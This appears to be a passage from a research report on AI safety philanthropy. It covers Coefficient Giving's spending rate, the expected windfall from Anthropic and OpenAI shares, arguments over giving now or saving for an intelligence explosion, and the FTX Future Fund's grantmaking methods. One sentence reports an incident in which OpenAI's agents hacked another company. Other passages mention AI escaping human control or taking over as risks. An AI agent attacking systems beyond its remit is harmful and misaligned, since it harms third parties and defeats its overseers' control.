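Cook and Corlouer's assumption of $3 billion is hard to believe now, because spending at the 2026 pace would use it up in about three years and Coefficient says it wants to keep growing. Capital of $20 billion would probably require the donors to stop funding most of their other causes. In the two middle rows, which are the most plausible, 2026 commitments are 10% to 17% of capital and 2026 payments are 5% to 11%.

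Payments are the better comparison with the model, because it assumes that money turns into research as soon as the funder spends it. But a promised grant has some effect before it is paid, because an organisation can hire once it knows the money is coming. On either measure, Coefficient has moved from below the recommended range in 2024 to somewhere inside it. Its spending rate is probably still well below the 30% that Cook and Corlouer's model gave for a problem of medium difficulty and a 2030 median. Commitments of $1 billion would reach 30% only if the donors meant to spend no more than $3.3 billion of their present capital on AI.

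This is the rate for one group of donors, while the recommended range is for the whole field. The field's rate depends mostly on how much of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI counts as AI safety money. The $250 million the foundation is expected to give is 5% of $5 billion, and its stake is worth many times $5 billion. If the whole stake counts, the field's spending rate is tiny. But the foundation also funds other causes, including life sciences, and plans to give only about a quarter of its 2026 grants to AI safety.

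### Steady growth or a jump?

Coefficient's giving has grown unevenly. Its grants to reduce catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, then stalled in 2023. Its AI giving grew by an average of about 28% a year from 2021 to 2024, then by 109% in 2025, and should grow by at least 185% in 2026. If Coefficient pays its grants over two years, its estimated payments would still rise by about 160% in 2026, so multi-year grants explain only part of the jump.

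In 2024, Berger estimated that the supply of grants above Coefficient's bar had been growing by about 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At that rate, $168 million in 2024 would grow to about $380 million in 2026. Coefficient expects to commit more than two and a half times that amount that year.

Some of the difference may be catching up, since Coefficient had been leaving good grants unfunded. It now also encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more, including bigger budgets for computing power and higher salaries. It made most of its largest ever catastrophic-risk grants (those over $20 million) in 2026. One $160 million grant, to a new research organisation called Resolution, is about a sixth of the year's expected AI total. It is hard to tell whether the last dollar still does as much good as it did in 2024. Coefficient says it still turns down many proposals, including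 good ones, which at least suggests that it hasn't abandoned its standards.

### Too slow or too much?

Coefficient itself has made the most specific criticism of the early years. Berger wrote that its technical safety spending in 2024 had been "too slow" and that it was now playing catch-up. He blamed trouble with senior hiring and disappointment with earlier technical grants, and thought the organisation had been slow to see that better AI was making technical safety research more productive. If he is right, the mistake was more about misjudging the returns to this research than about timelines.

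Others think Coefficient is still spending too slowly. In a discussion of its hiring in May 2026, one critic named five well-known safety organisations that could absorb another $10 million. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some organisations want money from other funders to avoid depending on one, others are waiting for a review its staff haven't had time for, and some could do good with more money but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar. The last reason matters most for the spending rate, because anyone who expects AGI by 2030 can reasonably ask what better use Coefficient is saving that money for.

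Some critics say there is already too much money. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called public distrust of AI manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who traces over $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors that includes Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Coefficient alone now expects to commit about that much in one year.

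The complaint is mainly about a few rich people's influence over public debate, so showing that the grants are cost-effective wouldn't answer it. In 2024, Berger responded to similar criticism by saying that Coefficient's grantees disagree profoundly with one another and that he wanted more funders to join. More have joined since, and Coefficient's share of the combined giving in the table of funders should fall from about 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, even as its own grants nearly triple.

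## Does money expected from AI companies make giving now worth more?

Coefficient Giving is speeding up its AI safety grants partly because it expects other donors to start giving, mostly with money from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If that money arrives, AI safety groups will have far more to spend in a few years than they have now, so a dollar given today could do more good than a dollar given then.

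### How much money is there, and who controls it?

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Buyers in the offering paid $83 a share, which values the company's 13.4 billion shares at $1.1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion valuation uses the opening trading price of $111.50, but the price had dropped to $88.30 by 20 November, according to *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026). The value of the pledge therefore fell from about $150 billion to $119 billion within days.

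The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued OpenAI at $850 billion and the foundation's stake at about $220 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the stake at about $130 billion, which would fit a company valuation of $500 billion.

| Source of money | Rough value | Who controls it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
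| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130bn to $220bn | a nonprofit | $1bn pledged for 2026, no end date |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112bn | the founders | not legally binding, shares locked up |
| Anthropic employees' giving | $60bn | employees and their donor-advised funds | most shares locked up until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $56bn | Anthropic | needs stockholders' approval, no minimum payout |

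Ransohoff estimated the employees' figure in May, when Anthropic was worth $900 billion. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares, and at one time it gave three shares for each one that some early hires donated.

The Public Benefit Fund would start with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it can pay people directly and give to charities. For the same reason, the 5% payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply to it.

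Much of the Anthropic money isn't available yet. Employees and insiders other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Four more releases between 15 December and 2 February bring the total to about 1.6 billion, roughly a tenth of the 15.5 billion shares covered by the lock-up agreements. Another 1.7 billion follow just after the company reports its 2026 results, and the rest over the following year. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before the spring. An employee who wants to give sooner could borrow against future gifts, or find a donor who will fund AI safety now in exchange for a later gift to the donor's preferred cause.

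Ransohoff added up $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders at the May valuation and $60 billion for its employees. If these donors gave 10% of that $370 billion a year, annual giving would be $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors gave 15%, it would be closer to $100 billion.

The 10% is the weakest part of this estimate. Berger called it "not a crazy assumption" in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, but warned that the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests. The political theorist Rob Reich, debating Berger, pointed out that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce less than $6 billion a year.

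### How much would go to AI safety?

All these figures cover every cause, from malaria to the arts. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend about a quarter of its 2026 grants on AI safety. Anthropic says it will keep its own safety research inside the company, and its main example of what the Public Benefit Fund might support is help for workers who lose out to AI. Nobody knows which causes the founders and employees will choose to fund. The table shows how much new money AI safety would get each year from $370 billion.

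| Yearly giving rate | 10% goes to AI safety | 25% goes to AI safety | All of it goes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $0.6bn | $1.4bn | $5.6bn |
| 5% | $1.9bn | $4.6bn | $18.5bn |
| 10% | $3.7bn | $9.3bn | $37bn |

The funders in the last section expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, so the first two columns imply total funding for the field of $2.4 billion to $11 billion a year. AI safety funding would need nearly all the money in Ransohoff's estimate to reach $40 billion, which people sometimes talk about as if it were imminent.

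### The dilution argument

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (jefftk, 2025), Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early warning system for engineered pandemics, gives an example in which he has $200,000 to donate and other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he holds back half of his money until next year, the charity loses about 9% of its funding this year and gains 1% next year. If returns are logarithmic, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as it would next year.

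If a field's yearly funding grows from F₀ to F₁, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor of (F₁/F₀)^η, where η is the curvature. A donor who waits needs their investments to grow by at least that factor to do as much good as they would by giving now.

| Growth in the field's yearly funding | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn to $6bn | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| $2bn to $10bn | 2.2 times | 5 times | 25 times |
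| $2bn to $40bn | 4.5 times | 20 times | 400 times |

With logarithmic returns to funding (η = 1), a twentyfold rise in funding means that invested money has to grow twentyfold to do as much good as giving it now. If the rise takes three years, the investment has to return 171% a year. Even the more plausible rise to $6 billion would require 44% a year, whereas a 5% annual return adds only 16% over three years.

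This is Trammell's argument for patient philanthropy with the timing reversed. Because the big donors will spend later, a small donor should give now.

A large funder's giving changes the field's total each year, so it may not want to give everything now. Suppose other donors will give $1 billion this year and $5 billion next year, and the funder has $6 billion to give over the two years. Ignoring investment returns, it should give $5 billion now and $1 billion next year, which makes the field's total $6 billion in both years. If it has only $3 billion, it should give it all now. Both results hold for any positive η. Coefficient Giving calls this smoothing, and concludes in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that funders with cash now should bring their spending forward to make up for donors whose money hasn't arrived yet.

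The formula assumes the field's opportunities stay the same as its funding grows, which is probably too pessimistic. A field with three times the money may also have more good researchers and organisations. When Coefficient more than tripled its technical safety grants in 2025, its staff thought each dollar did about as much good as before. They were judging their own grants, but if they were right, the field wasn't close to running out of good projects at that level of spending.

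Dilution also applies only to work that the new donors will pay for. Some advocates of faster giving want small donors to fund lobbying and watchdog groups that can't take money from AI companies or people close to them. Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. These limits are a good reason to fund such work but not to hurry, because if the new donors never fund lobbying, money for it will be just as scarce in 2029. A donor would need another reason to give now, such as a bill that Congress is about to vote on.

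### The seeding argument

Giving early can also prepare a field to use later money well. Organisations need time to hire, plan and expand, so Coefficient Giving thinks resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years, though it doesn't say how much more. A dollar invested at 5% grows to about $1.10 in two years, so a funder should prefer to give now only if a dollar given today is worth at least 10% more than a dollar given in two years.

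For some grants, the gain from giving now could easily be much larger. Suppose a funder spends $50 million on training grantmakers and helping people start new organisations, and this helps the field use $5 billion a year 2% better. That is worth $100 million a year, so the grant would pay for itself in six months. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who could start ambitious AI safety projects, especially staff at the leading AI companies. It has a similar scheme for global health, which will pay up to $10 million to develop the idea for a new fund and $10 million to $50 million or more to start running it. Coefficient will favour funds that could later absorb at least $100 million from other donors.

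Kaufman learned from running a project how slowly one grows, and he wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient began to fund it. In 2025 he and his wife drew on their savings to give away 81% of their income, up from the half they had usually given since 2014. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (jefftk, 2026), he says his main reason is that he thinks the next few years will decide whether AI goes well, and he treats the money expected from AI companies as a smaller reason. He also argues that savings will be mostly useless if AI goes badly and unnecessary if it goes well, so his family would miss the money only if AI turns out not to matter much. They expect to have given away all their savings outside their retirement accounts by 2028.

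Counting both dilution and seeding at full strength overstates the case for giving now. If seeding works, the field will have more good uses for money when the new donors arrive, so a dollar given then will lose less of its value. The case for giving now is therefore stronger for grants that build capacity than for a research project that another donor could pay for in 2028.

### What happened in global health

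The clearest test so far comes from outside AI safety. Coefficient Giving set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2026, almost as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it increased the amount mainly because it expected much more money later, from Good Ventures and others. AI progress was a secondary reason. If AI makes the world much richer, fewer people will need this sort of help, so a fund for global health should spend faster.

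Coefficient also halved its funding bar for global health. It had been looking for grants that save a year of healthy life for about $50, and it now accepts $100, the same as in 2022 and 2023. GiveWell had lowered its threshold earlier in the year, from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. A donor who held money back in 2025 and gave it in 2026 would need a third more to do the same good at GiveWell's threshold, and twice as much at Coefficient's.

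These numbers allow a rough check on the curvature. GiveWell's threshold fell by a quarter while its grants grew 2.4-fold, from $418 million committed in 2025 to about $1 billion expected in 2026. If nothing else had changed, η would be about 0.33, well below the logarithmic case (η = 1). But GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) attributes only about $90 million of the 2026 grants to the lower threshold. Most of the growth came from finding more good grants, because GiveWell's research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years and cuts in foreign aid had left more good programmes short of money. This supports the seeding argument more than the dilution argument. AI safety has fewer projects that can expand as a vaccination programme can, so its curvature may well be higher.

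Coefficient described the $1 billion as a one-off surge. It has since promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, so its plans, and perhaps its expectations, changed again within months.

### What if the money doesn't come?

Coefficient admits that the money it based its decision on may never arrive. The amount depends on the value of very volatile assets, the share of them that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to the cause in question. It thinks future funding is equally likely to be much larger than it expects or to be low or zero.

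Giving could end up at the low end for several reasons. Share prices could crash, and the movement already lost one such fortune when FTX went bankrupt. Donors could also leave their money in donor-advised funds for years. Reich worries about this because wealth advisers have an incentive to encourage it. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich said that despite this average, some accounts sit untouched for a lifetime. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

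The chance that no money comes weakens the dilution argument more than one might expect. With logarithmic returns, suppose the field's funding either rises from $2 billion to the level shown or stays where it is. A donor who waits would need this much investment growth to break even:

| Chance that the money arrives | Funding would rise to $6bn | Funding would rise to $40bn |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 times | 20 times |
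| 90% | 2.5 times | 6.9 times |
| 75% | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

If the money has a 50% chance of arriving, the twentyfold figure falls to less than two, because a saved dollar keeps its full value in the half of cases where the money doesn't arrive. If the chance of arrival is p, the break-even factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), no matter how large the windfall is or how quickly returns diminish. Donors should therefore spend more time estimating p than debating whether the total will be $37 billion or $100 billion.

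Giving now is still better in most of these cases. For money to grow by half in three years, it must return about 14% a year, nearly three times what Dickens expects from ordinary investments. To justify waiting, the donor would need a reason to think that money will buy far more later, such as MacAskill's claim that cheap AI labour will make money unusually powerful during an intelligence explosion.

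Seeding depends more on the expected money arriving. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised investment to build a supply chain for many more phones than it needs now. If the money never comes, much of that preparation will be wasted. An AI safety group that doubles its staff in the hope of future donors takes a bigger risk, since it may have to lay people off.

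### When funders' wealth rises with AI

These fortunes are largest when AI companies do well, which is also when transformative AI tends to look close. Existing funders' wealth also depends partly on AI companies. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit last year. The Public Benefit Fund would tie funding more closely to AI companies' success, because a 50% rise in Anthropic's value could lift the fund's holding from 5% to 7% of the company, more than doubling the holding's value.

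This correlation can cause large swings in spending. Under the hazard formula, a funder with $10 billion in AI shares, a median timeline of ten years and logarithmic returns should spend 8% a year, or $800 million. If the shares double and its median timeline falls to three years, it should spend 24% of $20 billion, or $4.8 billion. If the shares halve and its median timeline lengthens to 18 years, it should spend 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million. The budget of a field that depends on several such funders could therefore rise sixfold or fall by two-thirds, which would make it very hard for organisations to plan their hiring.

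The same correlation affects what a donor should own while waiting, because AI shares do well when the field has plenty of other funding and badly when it most needs another donor. Suppose a boom and a crash are equally likely. In the boom, AI shares triple and the field's funding rises from $2 billion to $40 billion. In the crash, the shares lose 70% and funding stays at $2 billion. On average the shares gain 65%. But if the good done grows with the logarithm of the field's funding, a dollar saved in AI shares does only 23% as much good as a dollar given today, while a dollar saved in cash does 53% as much.

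A reasonable argument for holding AI shares is that a boom may also mean dangerous AI is close, so donors would have more money just when safety work matters more. In the example, each dollar's worth of safety work would have to matter seven times as much in the boom for shares to do as well as cash. But if funding rises only to $6 billion, shares do almost as well as cash even when the stakes are the same in both cases, and any extra danger in the boom favours the shares. So a donor who expects little of the new money to reach AI safety has a better reason to hold AI shares than one who expects a lot of it to.

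AI companies' valuations can also fall while AI keeps improving, for example because a company loses to a rival or borrows too much. Anthropic's shares lost a fifth of their opening price within days, and nobody changed their timeline because of it. Redwood Research helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and Stan points out that such independent scrutiny of AI developers now depends on money that rises and falls with the developers' valuations. In the worst case, AI shares crash a year or two before dangerous systems arrive, and the field has to cut staff just when it needs them. A funder that sells some of its AI shares now would still have money to spend then.

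## Should large donors save most of their money for the intelligence explosion?

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, thinks large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most AI research and progress becomes very fast. MacAskill argued this in July 2026 in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal podcast conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson about early-stage research. The replies in August were mostly hostile.

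### The case for waiting

Dickens's donation rule and the hazard formula both assume that giving stops being useful once AGI arrives. MacAskill and Davidson don't think AGI is a hard deadline. If people still own property and make the important decisions while AI improves very quickly, donors can keep giving, and their money might achieve more than it does now.

One reason to save is that the donor may have far more money to give later. MacAskill and Davidson argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investment returns of plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, and that the market doesn't seem to have priced this in. The donor could also spend the larger sum faster. A safety organisation whose funding doubles now can't quickly find twice as many good researchers, but once AI systems can fully replace human workers, it can rent as many of them as it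 can afford.

When intellectual work becomes abundant, products that depend mostly on it, such as software, should also become cheap compared with land or factories. The patent system, which rewards people for the expensive work of inventing, would stop making sense. MacAskill and Davidson expect a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions do. A donor could direct AI researchers towards biodefence, information security and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside AI models. They also mention neglected armchair subjects, such as population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision).

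MacAskill returned to the subject in October with another colleague, Mia Taylor, in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). They discussed buying AI labour during the intelligence explosion and how donors might spend money after superintelligence exists.

The July conversation also covers several ways the argument could fail. New donors could crowd out those who waited, heavy spending could attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's paper on when to donate, written years earlier, addresses this last problem. People in a richer world fund the best opportunities first and leave the worse ones, but they also keep discovering new ones. An intelligence explosion would speed up both processes, so it's hard to say which would have the larger effect.

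MacAskill worries that the whole argument could fail because giving away large sums well may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of AI labour can speed up. Even a funder with many AI analysts has to wait for companies to respond to a new law before it can know whether the law works. If the explosion lasts a year, the funder may see the results of only one round of grants before it has to spend the rest of its money.

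### The replies

The most detailed reply is *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), from Manifund, a platform that passes donors' money on to projects. Manifund had seen a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. That is 10% to 17% of today's capital each year from 2027 to 2029, compared with under 2% in the draft.

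An American private foundation couldn't legally follow the draft, because it has to pay out about 5% of its assets every year. Manifund's range is close to the simple models' results. Under the hazard formula with logarithmic returns and the recent Metaculus median, a funder that starts at the end of 2026 gives away 47% of its starting capital by the end of 2029. That formula assumes money is useless after AGI, which MacAskill disputes.

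Manifund's main objection is that waiting would shrink a donor's share of total funding. The donors who are about to become rich already own AI shares, so their wealth will grow as fast as the fund of anyone who waits. In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors' $100 billion a year will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

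The $100 billion figure is very high for AI safety, since it matches the top of Ransohoff's estimates for giving to all causes. If AI donors gave away 10% of their wealth a year and a quarter of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $9 billion a year from them. After tenfold growth, the donor who waited would provide about 10% of the total. That is still only a fifth of the share they could have provided this year, so waiting makes sense only if a given share of the funding matters at least five times as much during the explosion. MacAskill may well believe it does.

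Manifund also doubts that human donors will have much to decide. MacAskill suggested that a donor could "offload" running a foundation to an aligned AI (one that reliably does what people want). To Manifund, waiting until AI is even better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. It would rather spend the money while people still have some power.

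The two sides also disagree about how much a donor can usefully spend today. MacAskill estimated the opportunities he would fund now at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". Manifund replied that Americans would spend $20 billion on the 2026 election, and that having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion seems extremely valuable. AI safety donors' $48 million was about 0.2% of that $20 billion. Manifund also suggested $100 million for its own regranting programme, so it has an interest in donors spending now.

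MacAskill's estimate helps explain why he and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $100,000 can give all of it to the opportunities that already look good, while someone with $10 billion would soon run out of them. Small donors may also earn less by waiting. A commenter on Dickens's essay about donation timing said that the AI hedge funds with the best records are hard for anyone who isn't very wealthy to get into.

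Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher. He called MacAskill's position "so bonkers" that he couldn't understand how MacAskill had arrived at it, in a passage that a commenter quoted under Carol N's post. He thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to help it go well. He argues that by the time the investments pay off, we will be dead, have lost, or be winning with abundant funding, and the money would have little leverage in any of these cases. He accepts that donors can hedge across different futures and that people can save for themselves.

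Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI speeds up the problem. This is probably his weakest point, at least for publicly traded shares, because someone who buys Nvidia shares pays another investor and the company gets nothing directly. The objection is stronger for someone who puts new money into a private AI company.

### Does the main danger come before the explosion or during it?

Mowshowitz's list of outcomes omits the one MacAskill's argument depends on, in which the explosion has begun, people are still in control, and nobody knows how it will end. The likelihood and length of such a period depend on which dangers one has in mind. If the main danger is that AI systems escape human control early on, the crucial safety work has to be ready before the explosion starts. But MacAskill also has later problems in mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse,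 2025) lists several, including dangerous new technologies, concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space.

But in the same paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these problems to future AI systems, because some challenges arise early and some windows of opportunity close early. They also suggest things to do today. A donor could accept all this and still save most of a large fund if the urgent work is fairly cheap.

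Some work takes a long time however much donors spend on it. Denkenberger, who quoted Mowshowitz in a comment on Carol N's post, gives the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks this work has to happen well before AGI, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to AGI. Timing also matters during the intelligence explosion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one AI company, and its baseline case favours shifting computing power from customers to safety research early in the takeoff. A donor who waits for the explosion and then takes a year to get organised might miss the best time to spend.

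### Would the investments really grow that much?

A fund would need to return about 115% a year to grow tenfold by the end of 2029, and about 360% a year to grow a hundredfold. Dickens thinks other investors have already noticed how well AI shares have done.

A commenter on Manifund's essay argued more bluntly that if outsize returns were that easy to get, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund replied that people who take AGI seriously had found some fairly obvious investments, including Anthropic, Nvidia and the hedge fund Situational Awareness, that had done far better than the wider market over the past couple of years. It still expects philanthropic giving to grow faster than these investments.

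Both sides can use the fund Situational Awareness as an example. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the fund and used borrowed money to bet on AI infrastructure. It reportedly returned 439% in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The portfolio then lost 67% in July, Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters. When AI shares fell, the banks demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell most of its shares to the investment firm Citadel just before the market recovered.

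The fund was still up 80% for the year. Someone who invested $100 million in January had about $180 million at the end of July, while someone who invested the same amount at the start of July had $33 million. Both could have held the same view of AI. Aschenbrenner admitted to investors that the fund had come unacceptably close to permanent losses.

This risk matters a lot to a donor with diminishing returns. A bet with a 50% chance of multiplying the money by 100 and a 50% chance of losing 99% of it multiplies the money by about 50 on average. But if the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, putting the whole fund into this bet is no better than keeping it in cash. One person Chen consulted cited an estimate from the AI model Claude of a 10% chance that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, but would have guessed higher.

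### Why high returns don't settle the question

Even a guaranteed tenfold return wouldn't show that a donor should wait. Suppose a donor funds a whole field alone, spends a share s of the fund now, and lets the rest grow G-fold before the explosion. With logarithmic returns, the later spending is worth

ln(G(1 − s)) = ln G + ln(1 − s)

The ln G term is the same for every s the donor could choose, so it doesn't affect the best choice. This is the same cancellation as in the Ramsey formula. Cheap AI labour doesn't affect the choice either, because if a dollar buys ten times as much research during the explosion, the value of every plan rises by ln 10.

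For other values of curvature, η, growth matters, but it can favour either spending now or saving. If the two periods are equally important, the best share to spend now is 1/(1 + G^((1 − η)/η)), where G is the factor by which saved money grows.

| Growth before the explosion | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 times (5% a year for three years) | 46% | 50% | 52% |
| 10 times | 9% | 50% | 76% |
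| 100 times | 1% | 50% | 91% |

When η = 0.5, very large budgets are still productive, so the donor should save nearly everything. If the money grows 19-fold, the donor should spend 5% now, which is the figure in MacAskill's draft. When η = 2, the donor will be so rich later that an extra dollar will hardly matter, so they should spend most of today's money now. MacAskill's case therefore depends more on the claim that AI labour removes hiring limits than on the size of the returns, because that claim is a reason to expect a low η during the explosion.

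### How much do good futures differ?

If returns are logarithmic, the best share to save depends on how much is at stake in each period and whether the donor can still act in the later one. Carol N thinks MacAskill and Mowshowitz really disagree about these two factors. MacAskill believes that if humanity survives, some possible futures are vastly better than others, so aiming for the best of them is worth more than preventing extinction. People who accept this "narrow target" view worry relatively less about extinction and may find it easier to see how to influence the future once the explosion has begun.

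A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let extinction be worth 0, the best future 1, and an ordinary future in which humanity survives v. Suppose that early grants reduce the risk of extinction and that late grants turn ordinary futures into the best one. Suppose also that doubling either budget shifts the same number of percentage points of probability. An early point is then worth v and a late point is worth 1 − v. The late grants count only if people are still in control and the donor can still use the money, which has probability q. The best share to spend early is

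s = v / (v + q(1 − v))

| Chance that late money still counts (q) | Ordinary future worth 80% of the best | Worth 50% | Worth 10% | Worth 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 53% | 11% | 6% |
| 50% | 89% | 67% | 18% | 10% |
| 25% | 94% | 80% | 31% | 17% |
| 10% | 98% | 91% | 53% | 34% |

A donor should spend as little as about 5% of the fund early only if they believe both that an ordinary future would waste nearly all of its potential and that late money will almost certainly still count. If an ordinary future is worth 10% of the best one, Manifund's 30% to 50% corresponds to a q of about 11% to 26%. A donor who thinks an ordinary future is at least half as good as the best should spend at least half the fund early, even if q is 100%.

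The assumption that both budgets shift the same number of points is a guess. If a few companies and governments settle everything in the first weeks of the explosion, doubling the late grants will shift fewer points, and the donor should spend more now. If cheap AI labour makes late grants unusually effective, the donor should spend less now.

### Who looks after the money in the meantime?

The chance that money saved for later will still help also depends on the donor, who might lose interest in the original cause or decide to keep the money. Dickens estimates that an individual's aims have a 10% chance of changing each year, which leaves a 73% chance that they stay the same for three years. If the explosion doesn't come until 2040, Erdil's median for full automation, that chance falls to 23%. For an institution that drifts at 0.5% a year, the chance is about 99% after three years and 93%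 by 2040.

MacAskill and Davidson therefore discuss ways for donors to bind their future selves. A donor could irrevocably hand control of the money to an independent foundation whose constitution defines its purpose. In the October conversation with Taylor, MacAskill argued that wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving to others, and the two discussed why donors might be reluctant. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs, had earlier considered a less drastic option in *Investing to Give*. It described a fund that would invest its members' contributions and pay them out when the long-term impact looked highest, "whether this is in five years or in 500 years".

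Such a foundation needs a way to decide when to start spending. A fixed date could be years too early or too late. If spending is supposed to start when the intelligence explosion begins, someone has to decide that it has begun, and forecasters might still be arguing about that halfway through. Trustees who can use their own judgement can respond to surprises, but then the donor depends on the trustees' values not drifting either.

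Once the explosion starts, the foundation may also need to use AI systems to choose grants quickly enough. A constitution written in 2026 would then have to govern AI systems that nobody has built yet. This makes Manifund's worry about control more serious, because the donor can't easily take the money back if those systems use it badly.

### Spending now to give better later

The two sides are closest on grants that prepare for the explosion, meaning spending now that would let a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. MacAskill distinguishes these from ordinary grants and from investing to give more later, and thinks they will often look best. Manifund largely agrees, but thinks ordinary grants already do much of this preparation, because new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn people's trust, and funders learn from checking how their earlier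 grants turned out. Manifund also doubts that going quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones works very well, and names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who did this.

Part of the disagreement may be about what to call these grants. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* points out that the argument for patience favours investing to have more resources later, and questions whether giving money away must count as spending. A grant that trains fifty grantmakers leaves the donor with less money but may give the field more of what it will need. If a donor counts such grants as saving, the gap between 5% and 30% narrows.

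How much a donor needs to give before the intelligence explosion depends on how fast it can increase its giving without wasting money. Suppose a donor with $10 billion wants to be able to give $10 billion well in 2030, and can at most triple its grants each year, roughly what Coefficient is doing in 2026. It must give about $370 million in 2027, $1.1 billion in 2028 and $3.3 billion in 2029, which adds up to $4.8 billion, or 48% of today's fund. If AI labour lets it increase its grants tenfold each year, it needs to give only $1.1 billion before 2030, or 11%. So if MacAskill's worry about slow real-world learning is right, even a donor who wants to give mostly during the explosion may have to spend at Manifund's rate until then.

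## What happens when funding rises quickly, collapses or is wound down on schedule?

A donor that wants to triple its grants every year has to find organisations that can use the money and people to choose the grants. AI safety funders have tried to grow this fast twice. The first attempt, in 2022, ended in a bankruptcy, and the second began in 2025 and is still going. Outside AI safety, a few large foundations have chosen a closing date years in advance and spent their money by then.

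### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in late February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). About $20 million of this was for AI. At that pace it would have spent $60 million to $70 million on AI in a year, not far below the $80 million that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent on AI risk in 2021.

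The fund was testing several ways to give money away quickly.

| Method | Grants and investments | Money | The staff's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff looked for grants themselves | 25 | $73m | good, but hard to expand |
| Regranting | 168 | $31m | the most promising |
| Open call for applications | 69, from over 1,700 applications | $26m | took too much staff time |

For the regranting programme, the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them recommend grants. Staff checked the recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. One regrantor wanted to pay a law student to work on biosecurity policy. The student's offer from a law firm was about to expire, and the fund approved the grant within 24 hours. Regranting took less than half as much staff time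 per dollar as the open call.

By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants from their budgets, while a few had spent all of theirs and received more.

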